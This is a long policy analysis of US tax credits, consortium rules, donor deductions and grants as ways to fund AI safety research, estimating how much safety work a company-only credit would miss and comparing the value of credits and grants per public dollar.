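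The limit of one-half would help protect the consortium's independence. If one company contributed $2 million of the $5 million and then withdrew over an unwelcome finding, the consortium would lose 40% of its income but could continue. The limit would not help if a finding embarrassed all five companies, for example by showing that the same attack defeated all their models.

The five-payer rule would also make the credit easy to lose. If one of the five companies dropped out in December, the consortium would no longer qualify and the other four would lose their credits. All five would also lose their credits if one company gave too large a share. For example, if one gave $6 million and the others gave $1 million each, the largest giver would have provided 60% of the total.

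Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so a safety consortium would do better to also recruit banks, hospitals and insurers that rely on AI and have reasons to want it safe. The energy rule refers to "persons" rather than companies, so a similar safety rule could probably let foundations count toward the required five.

Energy research counts only if it also meets the ordinary definition of qualified research, including the business tests. Congress would also need to change this condition for a safety version. Otherwise, the credit would reward companies for pooling work on their products, but not for much of the general research that a consortium is best placed to do.

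### Who keeps the credit

In all of these designs, the company receives the credit. AAU acknowledges that universities benefit "indirectly". A university that charges $1 million for a project receives $1 million whether or not its customer gets a credit.

The credit helps the researchers only if it changes what the company does. Suppose the company is willing to spend $1 million after the credit and passes all of its savings on to the university. An ordinary university contract earns a lasting credit of about 3.6%, after the section 280C reduction and the effect on later years, so the company could pay about $1.04 million, which gives the university an extra $37,000. With the basic research credit, the lasting rate is about 9.7%, so the company could pay about $1.11 million.

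The company could also keep the savings. A university group with rare expertise might negotiate a higher price, but a small institute that needs the work has little bargaining power.

The credit does much more good if it persuades a company to hire researchers it would not otherwise have hired, because the researchers then gain the whole $1 million at a small cost to the public. But a 3.6% discount will rarely change a company's decision, especially if the company worries about what the researchers might find. A flat 20% credit, like the one for energy consortia, is more likely to do so.

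### Rights, risk and unwelcome findings

A company can count a payment as contract research only if it signs the agreement before the work is done and has a right to the results. That right does not have to be exclusive, so a university can publish its findings and let other companies use them, as long as the paying company can too. The basic research credit leaves even more room for open research, because the definition of a basic research payment does not mention rights to the results.

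The company must also agree to pay even if the research fails. If the agreement promises $800,000 for the work and another $200,000 if it succeeds, only the $800,000 can count.

This rule helps researchers because it favors contracts that pay them even if the result is negative. It also means that a company cannot claim the credit for a prize, such as $1 million for anyone who can prevent a certain kind of dangerous behavior, because the company pays only for success. A winner that gives up all substantial rights to the method could not claim the credit either, even if it were a taxable business.

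None of this guarantees that the public will hear about a serious problem. If a university finds that a company's safeguard works much less well than the company believed, the company must still pay for the work, but the tax rules do not require it to let the university publish the result. The company can negotiate a veto over publication in the contract, if the university will accept one, or hire someone else next time.

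A new safety credit could exclude any contract that lets the sponsor block publication. It could still allow a short delay so that the company can fix a dangerous flaw before others learn how to exploit it. The ban would protect researchers who already have a contract, but it might make companies less willing to hire independent critics. The company would still choose the question and the researcher, so contracts are better suited to improving its products than to checking its claims.

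### Tax relief for donors

Donors can pay for safety research without asking for any rights to the results, and those who itemize can already deduct gifts to universities and 501(c)(3) organizations from their taxable income. The July 2025 tax law changed the limits on this deduction starting in 2026.

Suppose a donor with an income of $10 million gives $1 million in cash to a nonprofit safety institute and makes no other gifts. In 2025, at the top tax rate of 37%, the deduction would have saved the donor $370,000. Donors can now deduct only the part of their gifts above 0.5% of their income, here $50,000. The law also limits the value of deductions for people in the top tax bracket to 35 cents on the dollar. The same gift now saves the donor $332,500.

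This is less than before but still more than the $250,000 a company would get from the proposed 25% safety credit. The institute also receives the whole $1 million and can publish whatever it finds. Donors who give shares that have risen in value can also avoid capital gains tax, which could matter to AI company employees who hold a lot of stock.

The deduction saves people with ordinary incomes much less. Most Americans take the standard deduction instead of itemizing, and in 2025 they got no federal tax benefit from their gifts. They can now deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts a year, or $2,000 for a married couple. At a tax rate of 22%, a $1,000 gift saves the donor $220.

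Companies also face a new limit and can now deduct only the part of their total giving that exceeds 1% of their taxable income, up to the existing ceiling of 10%. Matrix, the imaginary AI developer with $1 billion of income, would get no deduction for a $1 million gift to a safety institute unless its total giving for the year exceeded $10 million. If it paid the institute the same amount under a research contract, it could normally deduct the cost and perhaps claim a credit. The 2026 rules therefore give companies a reason to choose contracts, which come with rights to the results, over gifts.

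Congress could add a credit for people who donate to safety research. The same 2025 law set a precedent by creating a credit for individuals who give to certain school scholarship organizations, starting in 2027. That credit covers the full amount of a gift, up to $1,700 a year, in states that choose to take part. A safety credit on this model would help most with small donations. A donor at the top tax rate who had to choose between the existing deduction and a 25% credit would save more with the deduction.

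A donor credit would also do little for grants from private foundations, which pay only a small tax on their investment income. Their donors generally took a deduction when they gave the money, perhaps many years ago. The credit would bring in more money for safety research only if it attracted new donors or led existing ones to give more.

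## How much AI safety research a company credit would miss

A tax credit that only companies can claim would miss most AI safety papers and probably more than half of the researchers. It might miss less than half of the money, because AI companies can spend far more on computing than universities and nonprofits. No one has measured the missed share directly, but several counts of people and papers allow a rough estimate.

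### Where safety researchers work

The most detailed public headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online survey of organizations. It estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each one, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. The corrected version has 604 FTEs in technical research at 67 active organizations. An earlier version had 620, mainly because it listed the nonprofit Apart Research twice.

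The survey groups organizations by research topic, but most of them are easy to sort by type of employer:

| Employer | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | 90 | 15% |
| 11 smaller companies | 73 | 12% |
| Universities | 131 | 22% |
| Nonprofits and independent researchers | 259 | 43% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |

Nearly all of the government researchers work for the UK AI Security Institute. They already have public funding, so it makes sense to leave them out of the count. Of the other 553 FTEs, 390 are at universities and nonprofits. A credit open to every company would therefore miss 71% of the FTEs counted.

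The credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would miss more, because it would cover only developers of frontier models. The four such developers in the survey have 90 of the 553 FTEs, so the credit would miss the other 84%. That includes companies such as Goodfire, which has 29 FTEs working on interpretability.

A few small groups are hard to classify, and some organizations change their legal form as they grow. If 30 of the 259 nonprofit FTEs worked for companies instead, the missed share would fall from 71% to 65%. Some nonprofit staff support research without doing much of it themselves. MATS trains new researchers, Constellation runs a shared research center, and the London Initiative for AI Safety hosts training programs. Excluding the 48 FTEs at these three organizations would lower the missed share from 71% to 68%.

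Including governance and policy work would raise the share that a company credit would miss. The survey lists 489 FTEs in these fields separately, and only 20 of them are at companies (OpenAI and Google DeepMind). But this list is too uneven to combine with the technical count, because it leaves out Anthropic's policy staff and includes some campaigners who aren't researchers.

### Higher counts of company staff

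The survey probably undercounts company researchers. Its author estimated each organization's staff from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and tried to count only teams that work on safety full time. Some readers were surprised by the counts of only 30 FTEs at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. The author agreed that these numbers could be too low, since both companies were growing quickly and other employees might work on safety some of the time.

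In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a "rough estimate" of how many people at AI companies focus on safety. The only available figure comes from a brief summary of the column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which gives Olson's count as about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

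This second-hand figure is too uncertain to replace the survey, but it can serve as a high estimate. The survey lists 85 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and does not include xAI. If these three companies and xAI together have 373, the total for all companies rises from 163 to 451, and the share a credit would miss falls from 71% to 46%.

The two counts may cover different kinds of work. According to Mentat, OpenAI reportedly has about 200 safety staff, while the survey lists 15 FTEs. The survey could have missed some OpenAI researchers, but probably not 185. Olson's count apparently does not define a safety role, so it could include people who write policy or deal with abusive users, many of whom do useful work that no research credit would cover.

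### Academics the survey leaves out

The survey also undercounts academics. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at UC Berkeley, commented that the group had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, while the survey lists 10. The same person pointed out that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organization, and that the survey leaves out many Chinese groups.

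The survey counts people at AI safety organizations, not everyone who does safety research, as its author accepted. A professor who splits the year evenly between new alignment methods and ordinary benchmarks would probably not appear in it.

There could be many such people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) identifies 20,690 authors of 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. About 45% of the papers are only about safety, 46% are only about ethics, and the rest combine the two. Some of the authors work for companies, and someone who helped with one experiment counts as much as someone who worked on safety for years. But if 5,000 of them were academics who spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add 500 FTEs, more than the survey counts at all universities and nonprofits combined.

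A more cautious correction is to assume that the survey undercounts every university group by as much as it did the Berkeley group. Universities would then have 236 FTEs instead of 131. The missed share would be 52% with Olson's higher count for companies and 75% with the survey's company count.

### Who publishes safety research

Paper counts include work by academics outside safety organizations. A public tracker uses a language model to classify papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, by their titles and abstracts. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026, and classifies 2,328 as AI safety research. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

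Google DeepMind has authors on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even if none of these papers overlapped, the three companies would appear on only 232, or 10%.

The other 90% includes work by other companies, so it is not all academic. The tracker's analysis of affiliations relies on a list of known safety organizations and misses roughly a tenth of the links it looks for. Still, most of the recent growth seems to come from people outside specialist safety organizations. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text had a link to an organization or funder on the list. This is further evidence that the survey misses many academics.

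Conference papers are a poor measure of some kinds of safety research, though. Anthropic publishes many results only on its own websites, and nonprofits release reports and blog posts that they never submit to a conference. The tracker found nine papers on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might be trying to cause harm. Redwood Research, a nonprofit with ten FTEs in the survey, specializes in that subject.

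Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, included work that companies published on their own websites. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities. They collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, searched the titles and abstracts for safety-related words, and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

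Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also divided each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked for OpenAI, half the paper counted as OpenAI's. Counted this way, the universities had 438 papers and the companies 255, and the academic share fell from 67% to 63%.

These percentages probably understate how much of all AI safety research is done outside companies. The study covers most of the leading AI companies in the United States, but only six of the country's universities and no independent nonprofits. It may miss some company work too, since the team did not collect papers from Meta's website.

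Companies have a very small share in a much broader count. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, counts about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023. In ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon University alone has 646 articles and Google has 363. The ten most productive companies together appear on at most 1,787 articles, roughly 3% of the world total. But ETO tries to include everything that people commonly link to AI safety, and some articles lack information about where their authors work, so its figures are weak evidence of who studies the risks of the most advanced models.

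The definition of safety affects both the total amount of safety research and the share done by companies. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classifies discrimination and privacy as AI ethics rather than safety, and finds 2,182 safety papers among 69,290 at ten conferences. Only 11% of those safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Strauss and colleagues include ethics and bias in safety, and find that only academics now pay attention to those topics. The broader definition is closer to what Congress might subsidize, because the 2025 tax proposal would also cover fairness and privacy. Under that definition, more of the eligible research would take place outside companies.

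### Influence and neglected topics

Strauss and colleagues found that the five companies' papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. The true gap is probably larger, because the data don't include an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations.

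If citations are a fair measure of influence, a company credit would cover a much larger share of the important work than of all papers. Companies have developed methods that the whole field uses, such as training models with human feedback. But a paper about a famous product gets attention that an equally good university paper might not, and companies often build on ideas that academics developed.

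Citations also reveal little about subjects that companies rarely study. Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers in their sample for words related to particular risks and uses. After they divided the credit among institutions, the universities had 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but the ratio varied widely by topic:

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
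| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Companies published nearly as much as the universities on factual and coding errors, which make a product worse for its users. They published much less on misinformation, which often harms people other than the customer. One would expect this if companies prefer safety research that improves their products. But a simple keyword search is limited evidence, and not all of these papers are about safety.

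Universities also rarely studied the topics in the table, which appeared in 6% of academic papers and 4% of company papers. None of the papers on behavioral risks dealt with addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them. Researchers outside companies often lack the necessary data, such as records of how people use a chatbot over several months, so funding them would fill only some of these gaps.

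Papers may also become a worse measure of company research. Strauss and colleagues report a steep fall in Google DeepMind's published work on generative AI between 2023 and 2024, and mention that the company may be holding back results for competitive reasons. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) describes a broader decline, up to 2024, in the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences. If a company does the same amount of safety research but publishes less of it, its share of papers falls even though a credit would cover just as much of its work.

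### The share of spending

There are no reliable public figures for what companies, universities and nonprofits each spend on safety research, including computing. Even a company might struggle to calculate its own total, because it can use the same chips to train a commercial model one week and run a safety experiment the next.

Companies' promises are a poor basis for estimating how much safety research they do. An estimate based on the computing power OpenAI promised its safety team would have been at least ten times too high.

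The survey has 2.4 researchers at universities and nonprofits for every one at a company, so companies account for most of the spending if they spend more than 2.4 times as much per researcher. This seems likely for experiments on the largest models, but less likely for theoretical work.

If companies spent five times as much per researcher, universities and nonprofits would account for 32% of spending using the survey's company headcount, or 15% using Olson's. The true ratio could be much higher or lower.

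A credit that missed universities and nonprofits could miss a lot of research even if they accounted for a small share of spending. If a company spent another $50 million on computing for one safety project, their share would fall, but they would still be doing as much research as before. The credit might not cover all of that $50 million, since the existing research credit excludes equipment that a company buys.

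### Company research that would not qualify

The shares above assume that a credit would cover everything a company's safety researchers do. If Congress used the rules of section 41, much of their work might not qualify.

The credit excludes routine quality testing, which could affect a lot of company safety work. Strauss and colleagues found that testing and evaluation is one of the two main areas of company safety research, along with alignment. A team that develops a new way to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon is probably doing research. If it later runs the same test on every new model, the work looks more like quality control. The credit would cover only developing the test, though running it repeatedly may do more to protect the public.

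The rule excluding research done after a product's commercial release would probably affect less of the published work. Strauss and colleagues estimate that only 15% to 35% of testing and evaluation papers deal substantially with what happens after release. A company that studied whether its current chatbot gave worse medical advice in long conversations might get no credit. It could try to classify the study as development of its next model, which would often be reasonable for a company that releases several models a year.

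Because the credit excludes social science, it could miss research on how AI influences people. An experiment on whether a chatbot can change voters' opinions might count as political science or psychology, even if engineers ran it. A technical method for making the chatbot less manipulative would be more likely to qualify, so the credit could pay a company to fix a problem but not to find out how serious it was.

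These three exclusions would make the credit least useful for some of the subjects that companies already neglect. A new safety credit could drop them, but it would need another way to separate research from the ordinary cost of running a product.

The credit also covers only research done in the United States. Google DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller AI company, are both headquartered in London and account for 40 of the survey's 163 company FTEs. Some of DeepMind's safety researchers work in the United States, but the credit would exclude those in Britain. The survey's count of FTEs outside companies also includes people abroad, such as a group of ten at Peking University, so limiting the whole comparison to the United States could raise or lower the missed share.

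Many of the 11 smaller companies in the survey might have to wait for a taxable profit before they could use the credit, although the youngest might be able to use it against payroll tax. OpenAI and Anthropic might also owe little tax if they deduct enough research and computing costs. If only Google and Meta could use the credit right away, it would at first benefit the employers of at most 35 of the 553 FTEs, though the other companies could still benefit later.

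### A likely range

The table below shows the percentage of technical safety researchers, outside government, whose work a company credit would miss.

| Assumption | Using the survey's company headcount | Using Olson's count for four companies |
|---|---|---|
| All companies can claim | 71% | 46% |
| The same, but with 80% more university researchers | 75% | 52% |
| Only frontier developers can claim | 84% | 55% |
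| All companies can claim, but a quarter of their safety work does not qualify | 78% | 60% |

The second row is probably the best guide, because the survey seems to undercount academics whichever company figure is right. In that row, the missed share is between about half and three-quarters. However, the 80% correction comes from a single Berkeley group, and the one-quarter figure in the last row is only an illustration.

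The range also assumes that the mix of employers has not changed much since the September 2025 survey. The number of technical researchers had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate the total would reach roughly 770 by December 2026. If most of the new researchers joined AI companies, the missed share would now be lower.

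## What a public dollar buys through a credit and through a grant

A credit that misses half of all safety researchers could still be good value if each dollar produced much more research than a dollar of grants. Economists have studied both for decades, but none of the studies described here measures AI safety research. They cover business research in general, and medical, energy and military research.

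A credit is usually judged by how much extra research it causes for each dollar of tax the government gives up. Suppose Matrix, the imaginary AI developer, would spend $40 million on safety research without any help, and the government offers a 25% credit on all its safety spending. If Matrix raises its spending to $50 million, the government pays $12.5 million and gets $10 million of extra research, or $0.80 for each dollar. If Matrix raises its spending to $44 million, the government pays $11 million for $4 million of extra research, or $0.36 for each dollar. In both cases, most of the credit pays for research Matrix would have done anyway.

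Rao and Simcoe point out in *Tax Incentives for Research & Development* that a government might reasonably pay more than a dollar for a dollar of research if other people benefit enough from it. A credit that produces less than $1 of research per public dollar is therefore not necessarily wasteful.

### Evidence from American and British tax breaks

In the 1980s and early 1990s, a dollar of the US research credit led to about a dollar of extra research spending on average, according to Guenther. The estimates behind this figure vary a lot. One review of 11 studies, by Laura Tyson and Greg Linden, found that each dollar of credit led to well under a dollar of extra spending in the credit's first few years and between $0.95 and $2.96 from 1985 to 1997. Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen also estimated roughly a dollar in 1999, but warned that this could be too high because companies had a reason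 to reclassify other spending as research.

The effect of a credit is hard to isolate because a company's research plans also determine how much credit it gets. Nirupama Rao, who co-wrote the recent review, dealt with this in an earlier study by using changes in the law that affected some companies more than others. Using confidential tax returns from 1981 to 1991, Rao estimated that each dollar of the credit led to $1.80 of research. The study's design is better than that of most early studies, but it covers companies from the same period. Every study of the American credit in Rao and Simcoe's review uses data more than thirty years old.

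The Congressional Research Service's estimate of the credit's effect depends heavily on which study it uses. If companies increase their research by 1% when its cost falls by 1%, as earlier work suggested, the current credit raises business research by 8.6%. If they increase it by 4%, the top of the range in recent work, the credit raises it by 34.3%. The agency also concludes that the credit's complicated base does not work, and that the credit is no better at rewarding extra research than a flat credit on all research would be.

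Some of the strongest evidence comes from Britain. In August 2008 the government doubled the size limits for its most generous research tax relief, so that companies with up to €86 million of assets could qualify. *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020) compared companies just below the new asset limit with otherwise very similar companies just above it. It used their assets in 2007, before most companies would have had a reason to adjust them.

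The change cut the cost of research by about a fifth for companies that newly qualified. Research spending more than doubled among companies below the limit, and they filed about 60% more patents. The extra patents make it less likely that companies had merely relabeled other spending. The team calculated that from 2006 to 2011, British research tax relief as a whole brought in about $2 of private research for each public dollar. In the published version, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023) attribute the large effects to companies that had trouble raising money.

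A recent change in American law provides similar evidence. From 2022 until the 2025 tax law, companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research over several years instead of taking it at once. Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025), in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, compared companies whose financial years ended at different times, because the rule applied to some earlier than others. They found that the rule raised the share of income that affected companies paid in tax by about 10 percentage points.

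An earlier summary of their study, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024), estimated that the most research-intensive companies cut their research by $12.2 billion in the first year. Research also fell at companies short of money and at those operating only in the United States. This is good evidence that American companies still respond to taxes, but the rule took cash from them suddenly, so a new credit might not raise research by as much.

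In *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019) weighed national and company-level studies together and concluded that a 10% fall in the after-tax cost of research leads to at least 10% more research in the long run. A research credit therefore probably increases research at a typical company, but the leading AI companies are not typical.

### Large companies respond less

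The broadest comparison is *The impact of R&D tax incentives* (2023), from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. National experts ran the same analysis on confidential company records from up to 21 countries, not including the United States. On average, a dollar of tax relief led to $1.37 of research.

Companies varied widely around this average. Each dollar of relief led to $1.62 of research at companies with fewer than 50 employees, but $0.35 at those with 250 or more. The number of employees mattered mainly because small companies tend to do little research. Among companies that already averaged more than $2 million of research, a dollar of relief led to $0.28, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Leading AI companies spend billions, far more than the companies in this group.

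In the United States, large corporations (those with more than $250 million in receipts) also claim over 85% of federal research credits, according to Rao and Simcoe. They cite a later paper by members of the OECD team, which covers 14 countries up to 2021 and puts the overall effect at $0.66 per dollar.

Smaller companies respond more to research tax incentives but often get less from them. *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States* (Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) calculates the value of all research tax benefits from 2012 to 2016, allowing for delays in receiving them. The average company received $0.36 for each dollar it spent on research, but young, small companies that were losing money received only $0.23.

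British tax officials reached a very different conclusion about large companies. Scott and Glinert (2020), in *Evaluation of the Research and Development Expenditure Credit (RDEC)*, estimated that each pound of the British credit, which mainly goes to large companies, led to between £2.40 and £2.70 of extra research. They studied only companies that had claimed for at least six years in a row, and did not compare them with companies outside the tax schemes. That makes it harder to separate the credit's effect from other reasons these companies' research was growing.

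The OECD's low figure seems a better guide to the leading AI companies than the high British one. The main explanation for strong responses to a credit is that some companies cannot borrow or raise enough money for research they want to do. A company that can raise billions of dollars from investors does not have this problem.

A credit's design could still affect how well it works. The OECD found that companies responded nearly twice as strongly in countries that pay refunds to loss-making companies, and about three times as strongly where companies can use the relief against payroll taxes, though the payroll estimate is imprecise. Both findings suggest that a safety credit would work better if AI companies without taxable profits could use it immediately.

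### Research and development

In the OECD study, tax relief and direct funding (grants and government contracts for research) had similar effects on average. All of the direct funding went to companies. A dollar of direct funding led to $1.48 of research, including the government's dollar, compared with $1.37 for tax relief, a gap too small to mean much.

Estimates for individual countries differ on whether direct funding or tax relief works better. In Canada, a dollar of direct funding led to $1.89 of research and a dollar of tax relief to $0.89. In the Netherlands, direct funding led to $1.05 and tax relief to $2.49 or $3.07, depending on the method. Results also differed between two Italian credits, with a dollar leading to $0.59 of research under one that ended in 2009 and $2.24 under another that began in 2015.

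Tax credits and grants differ more clearly in the kind of work they encourage. Economists distinguish research, which produces new knowledge, from experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to create or improve products. In the OECD data, a 10% fall in the after-tax cost led companies to do about 8% more development but only 2% more research. Large companies did about 3.5% more development, with no clear change in research. Direct funding is better than tax incentives at encouraging basic and applied research, according to the OECD's web summary *R&D tax incentives*.

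If AI companies respond to a credit as other large companies do, it would mostly produce more development, such as adapting a known method to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions. It would do less for research, such as investigating why models sometimes deceive their users, which might produce nothing to sell. Companies already publish nearly as much as universities on errors that make a product worse, so the credit would add to safety work that is relatively well supported.

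Subsidies for applied work could even make basic research less attractive. In *Basically Trapped* (2025), a theoretical model of a whole economy, a subsidy for applied research raises skilled workers' pay, which makes basic research more expensive without helping it. A subsidy for basic research alone, costing 1% of national income, improves overall welfare by 3.64% in the model. That number depends heavily on assumptions about how far the benefits of basic research spread, so the wage mechanism is more useful than the estimate.

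The OECD results are more encouraging for a credit that supports outside researchers. A 10% fall in the after-tax cost of research led companies to buy about 18% more research from others and do about 5% more themselves. Among large companies, outside research rose by about 4.5% and in-house research hardly changed. The outside researchers could be other companies, and in Canada tax relief had no measurable effect on spending on outside research. Still, a credit for hiring a university or safety institute might change an AI company's behavior more than a credit for research by its own staff.

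Governments can also combine the two kinds of support. In the OECD study, companies with more direct funding responded more strongly to tax relief, but other studies it cites suggest this is true mainly of small companies. For larger ones, grants and credits may substitute for each other.

### What grants have achieved

The effect of a grant is hard to measure because agencies try to fund the best researchers, who would probably achieve more than others even without the money. Bloom and colleagues describe several studies that avoid this problem. Each measures something different, and none gives a figure for university research directly comparable with the OECD's estimates.

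In 2011, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared academics who had narrowly won a large grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, with academics who had narrowly missed one. The winners published about one more paper over five years, an increase of 7%. The gain was small for such a large grant, probably partly because many of the unsuccessful applicants found other money and carried on. The effect was larger for researchers who seemed to depend more on the NIH.

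Safety researchers outside companies have few large funders, so a grant might make more difference to them than to the average medical researcher. Even if a government grant replaces one from a foundation that specializes in AI safety, it can still add to safety research, because the foundation can use its money for another safety project.

Pierre Azoulay and colleagues used differences in NIH funding between research areas that came close to a natural experiment, and found that an extra $10 million for academics led private companies to file 2.7 more patents. Patents would be a poor measure of success in AI safety, where many researchers publish their methods for anyone to use. But the study shows that companies build on government-funded university research, and much outside safety research would have to reach AI products the same way.

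Sabrina Howell studied small companies that applied for energy research grants from a US government program. Officials had ranked the applications, so Howell could compare companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital and also increased its revenue and patents. A start-up that sells safety tests might benefit in the same way, but Howell's main result does not apply to a nonprofit institute, which has no shares to sell to venture capitalists.

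Enrico Moretti and colleagues studied military research, where budgets often change for political reasons unrelated to the quality of the science. When publicly funded research at private companies rose by 10%, the companies' own research spending rose by 3%, so public money attracted private money instead of replacing it. For example, if a company did $100 million of research for the military and $100 million with its own money, another $10 million from the government would lead it to spend about $3 million more of its own.

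Bloom and colleagues think grants have a major advantage over tax relief because funders can choose the work, and basic university research is likely to benefit more people than research close to the market. Their review supports using both. In a 2020 proposal for the Hamilton Project, a Brookings Institution program, Van Reenen suggested giving 30% of a new innovation fund to direct grants, 25% to tax credits, and most of the rest to training and encouraging future scientists and inventors.

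### How a safety credit might differ

Most of these studies measure whether a tax break increases a company's total research. If a safety credit only led a company to move engineers from capability work to safety, such a study would find no effect, even though the credit had done what its supporters wanted. AI companies might therefore respond more strongly to a safety credit than large companies do to a general one.

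Relabeling may be a bigger problem for a safety credit than for a general one, because tax officials would have to decide whether work was about safety as well as whether it was research. In the Chinese and British cases below, officials had to decide only whether it was research. Under a generous Chinese tax break, companies had relabeled about a quarter of the spending they reported as research, according to a study that Rao and Simcoe cite. Rao and Simcoe consider this a likely upper limit for countries with weaker incentives and better audits. In Britain, error and fraud came to about 6% of research tax relief in 2024–25, down from earlier years, according to TaxWatch's *Are small businesses tax dodgers or tax victims?*.

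### Spending $100 million

A simple calculation shows which of these uncertainties matters most. Suppose the government has $100 million to spend, including administration, on either a credit for AI companies or grants to universities and nonprofits. The extra safety research it gets is:

extra safety research = money left after administration × extra research per dollar × share that is truly about safety

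The starting assumptions below are only illustrative. The $1 for the credit comes from the older American studies, and the 75% reflects the Chinese estimate of relabeling. For grants, the assumptions are that a fifth of the money replaces other funding and that expert reviewers exclude most projects that are not really about safety. The administrative costs are guesses, and are higher for grants because someone has to review the proposals.

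| | Credit for AI companies | Grants to universities and nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative cost | 2% | 10% |
| Extra research per dollar paid out | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Share that is truly safety research | 75% | 90% |
| Extra safety research | $73.5 million | $64.8 million |

The credit comes out slightly ahead, but fairly small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. With the other assumptions held fixed, grants come out ahead if a dollar of credit leads to less than about $0.88 of research, if less than about 66% of the companies' extra research is truly about safety, or if a dollar of grants leads to more than about $0.91 of research.

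| Change to one assumption | Credit | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| None | $74 million | $65 million |
| AI companies respond like large companies in the OECD study ($0.35 per dollar) | $26 million | $65 million |
| AI companies respond like regular claimants of the British credit ($2.40 per dollar) | $176 million | $65 million |
| Only half of the companies' extra research is truly about safety | $49 million | $65 million |
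| Half of the grant money replaces other funding | $74 million | $41 million |
| Grants attract as much other money as direct funding for companies did in the OECD study ($1.48 per dollar) | $74 million | $120 million |
| Administration uses up 25% of the grant money | $74 million | $54 million |

Administrative cost matters much less than how companies respond. Even if grants cost nothing to run, they would produce $72 million of safety research, slightly less than the credit would under the starting assumptions. Cheaper administration is not a strong reason to choose a credit, though critics of slow grant committees may be right about the delays.

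To meet the $0.88 threshold, a 25% credit on all of Matrix's safety spending would have to raise that spending by 28%, from $40 million to about $51 million. This is possible if many of Matrix's decisions between safety and capability work are close, but it is a lot to expect from a 25% discount because large companies usually respond weakly to such discounts.

A credit on only the increase in spending would cost less, but it would need a baseline close to what Matrix would have spent anyway, and the existing research credit has never had such a baseline.

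The calculation also treats every dollar of safety research as equally useful. Guenther makes the general point that a credit and a grant can produce the same amount of research with very different benefits. Even if AI companies responded as strongly as the British study suggests, grants would be the better choice as long as a dollar of the research they funded was worth at least 2.7 times as much as a dollar of the companies' research. That could be true of an independent test that revealed a serious flaw, but probably not of an average project.

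The comparison also depends on the type of research. A credit could plausibly match or beat grants for work close to a product. But the OECD found no clear response to credits from large companies for research with no product in view, so $100 million of credits might produce almost no additional research of that kind, and grants would be ahead in every row of the table.

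## Whether a credit draws safety researchers into company labs

A company that hires more safety researchers because of a tax credit may take some of them from universities and nonprofits. If it does, safety research overall grows by less than the company's research does. No study has measured how a safety credit affects where researchers work, so the best evidence comes from other research subsidies and from AI academics who have already moved to companies.

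### The cost of hiring a researcher

Suppose an AI company offers a safety researcher $400,000 a year, and a nonprofit institute pays the same person $200,000. A 25% credit on wages would reduce the company's cost to $300,000, while the institute would still pay $200,000.

The company could keep the $100,000 it saves or use it to raise its offer. If it was willing to spend $400,000 without the credit, it can now offer about $533,000, because it gets back about $133,000 of that salary through the credit. The gap between the two offers would then grow from $200,000 to about $333,000.

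This might not change many minds, because someone who stays at an institute for half the pay probably cares about something else, such as the freedom to choose a topic. The credit may matter more by creating jobs. Suppose Matrix spends its whole $40 million safety budget on 100 researchers at $400,000 each. If each dollar of a 25% credit leads to a dollar of extra research, Matrix hires about 33 more people. If each dollar leads to $0.35 of extra research, as it did for the large companies in the OECD study, Matrix hires about 10 more.

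The existing research credit has a much smaller effect. Its lasting value of about 5.5% comes to $22,000 on a $400,000 salary.

### The gap in pay

AI companies already pay safety researchers very well. Anthropic's March 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, offers $350,000 to $500,000 a year plus equity, which can be worth more than the salary. Epoch AI's *Economics of Superstar AI Researchers* roughly estimates total pay at $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher and $1 million for a typical researcher at a leading AI company. A few stars earn more than $30 million.

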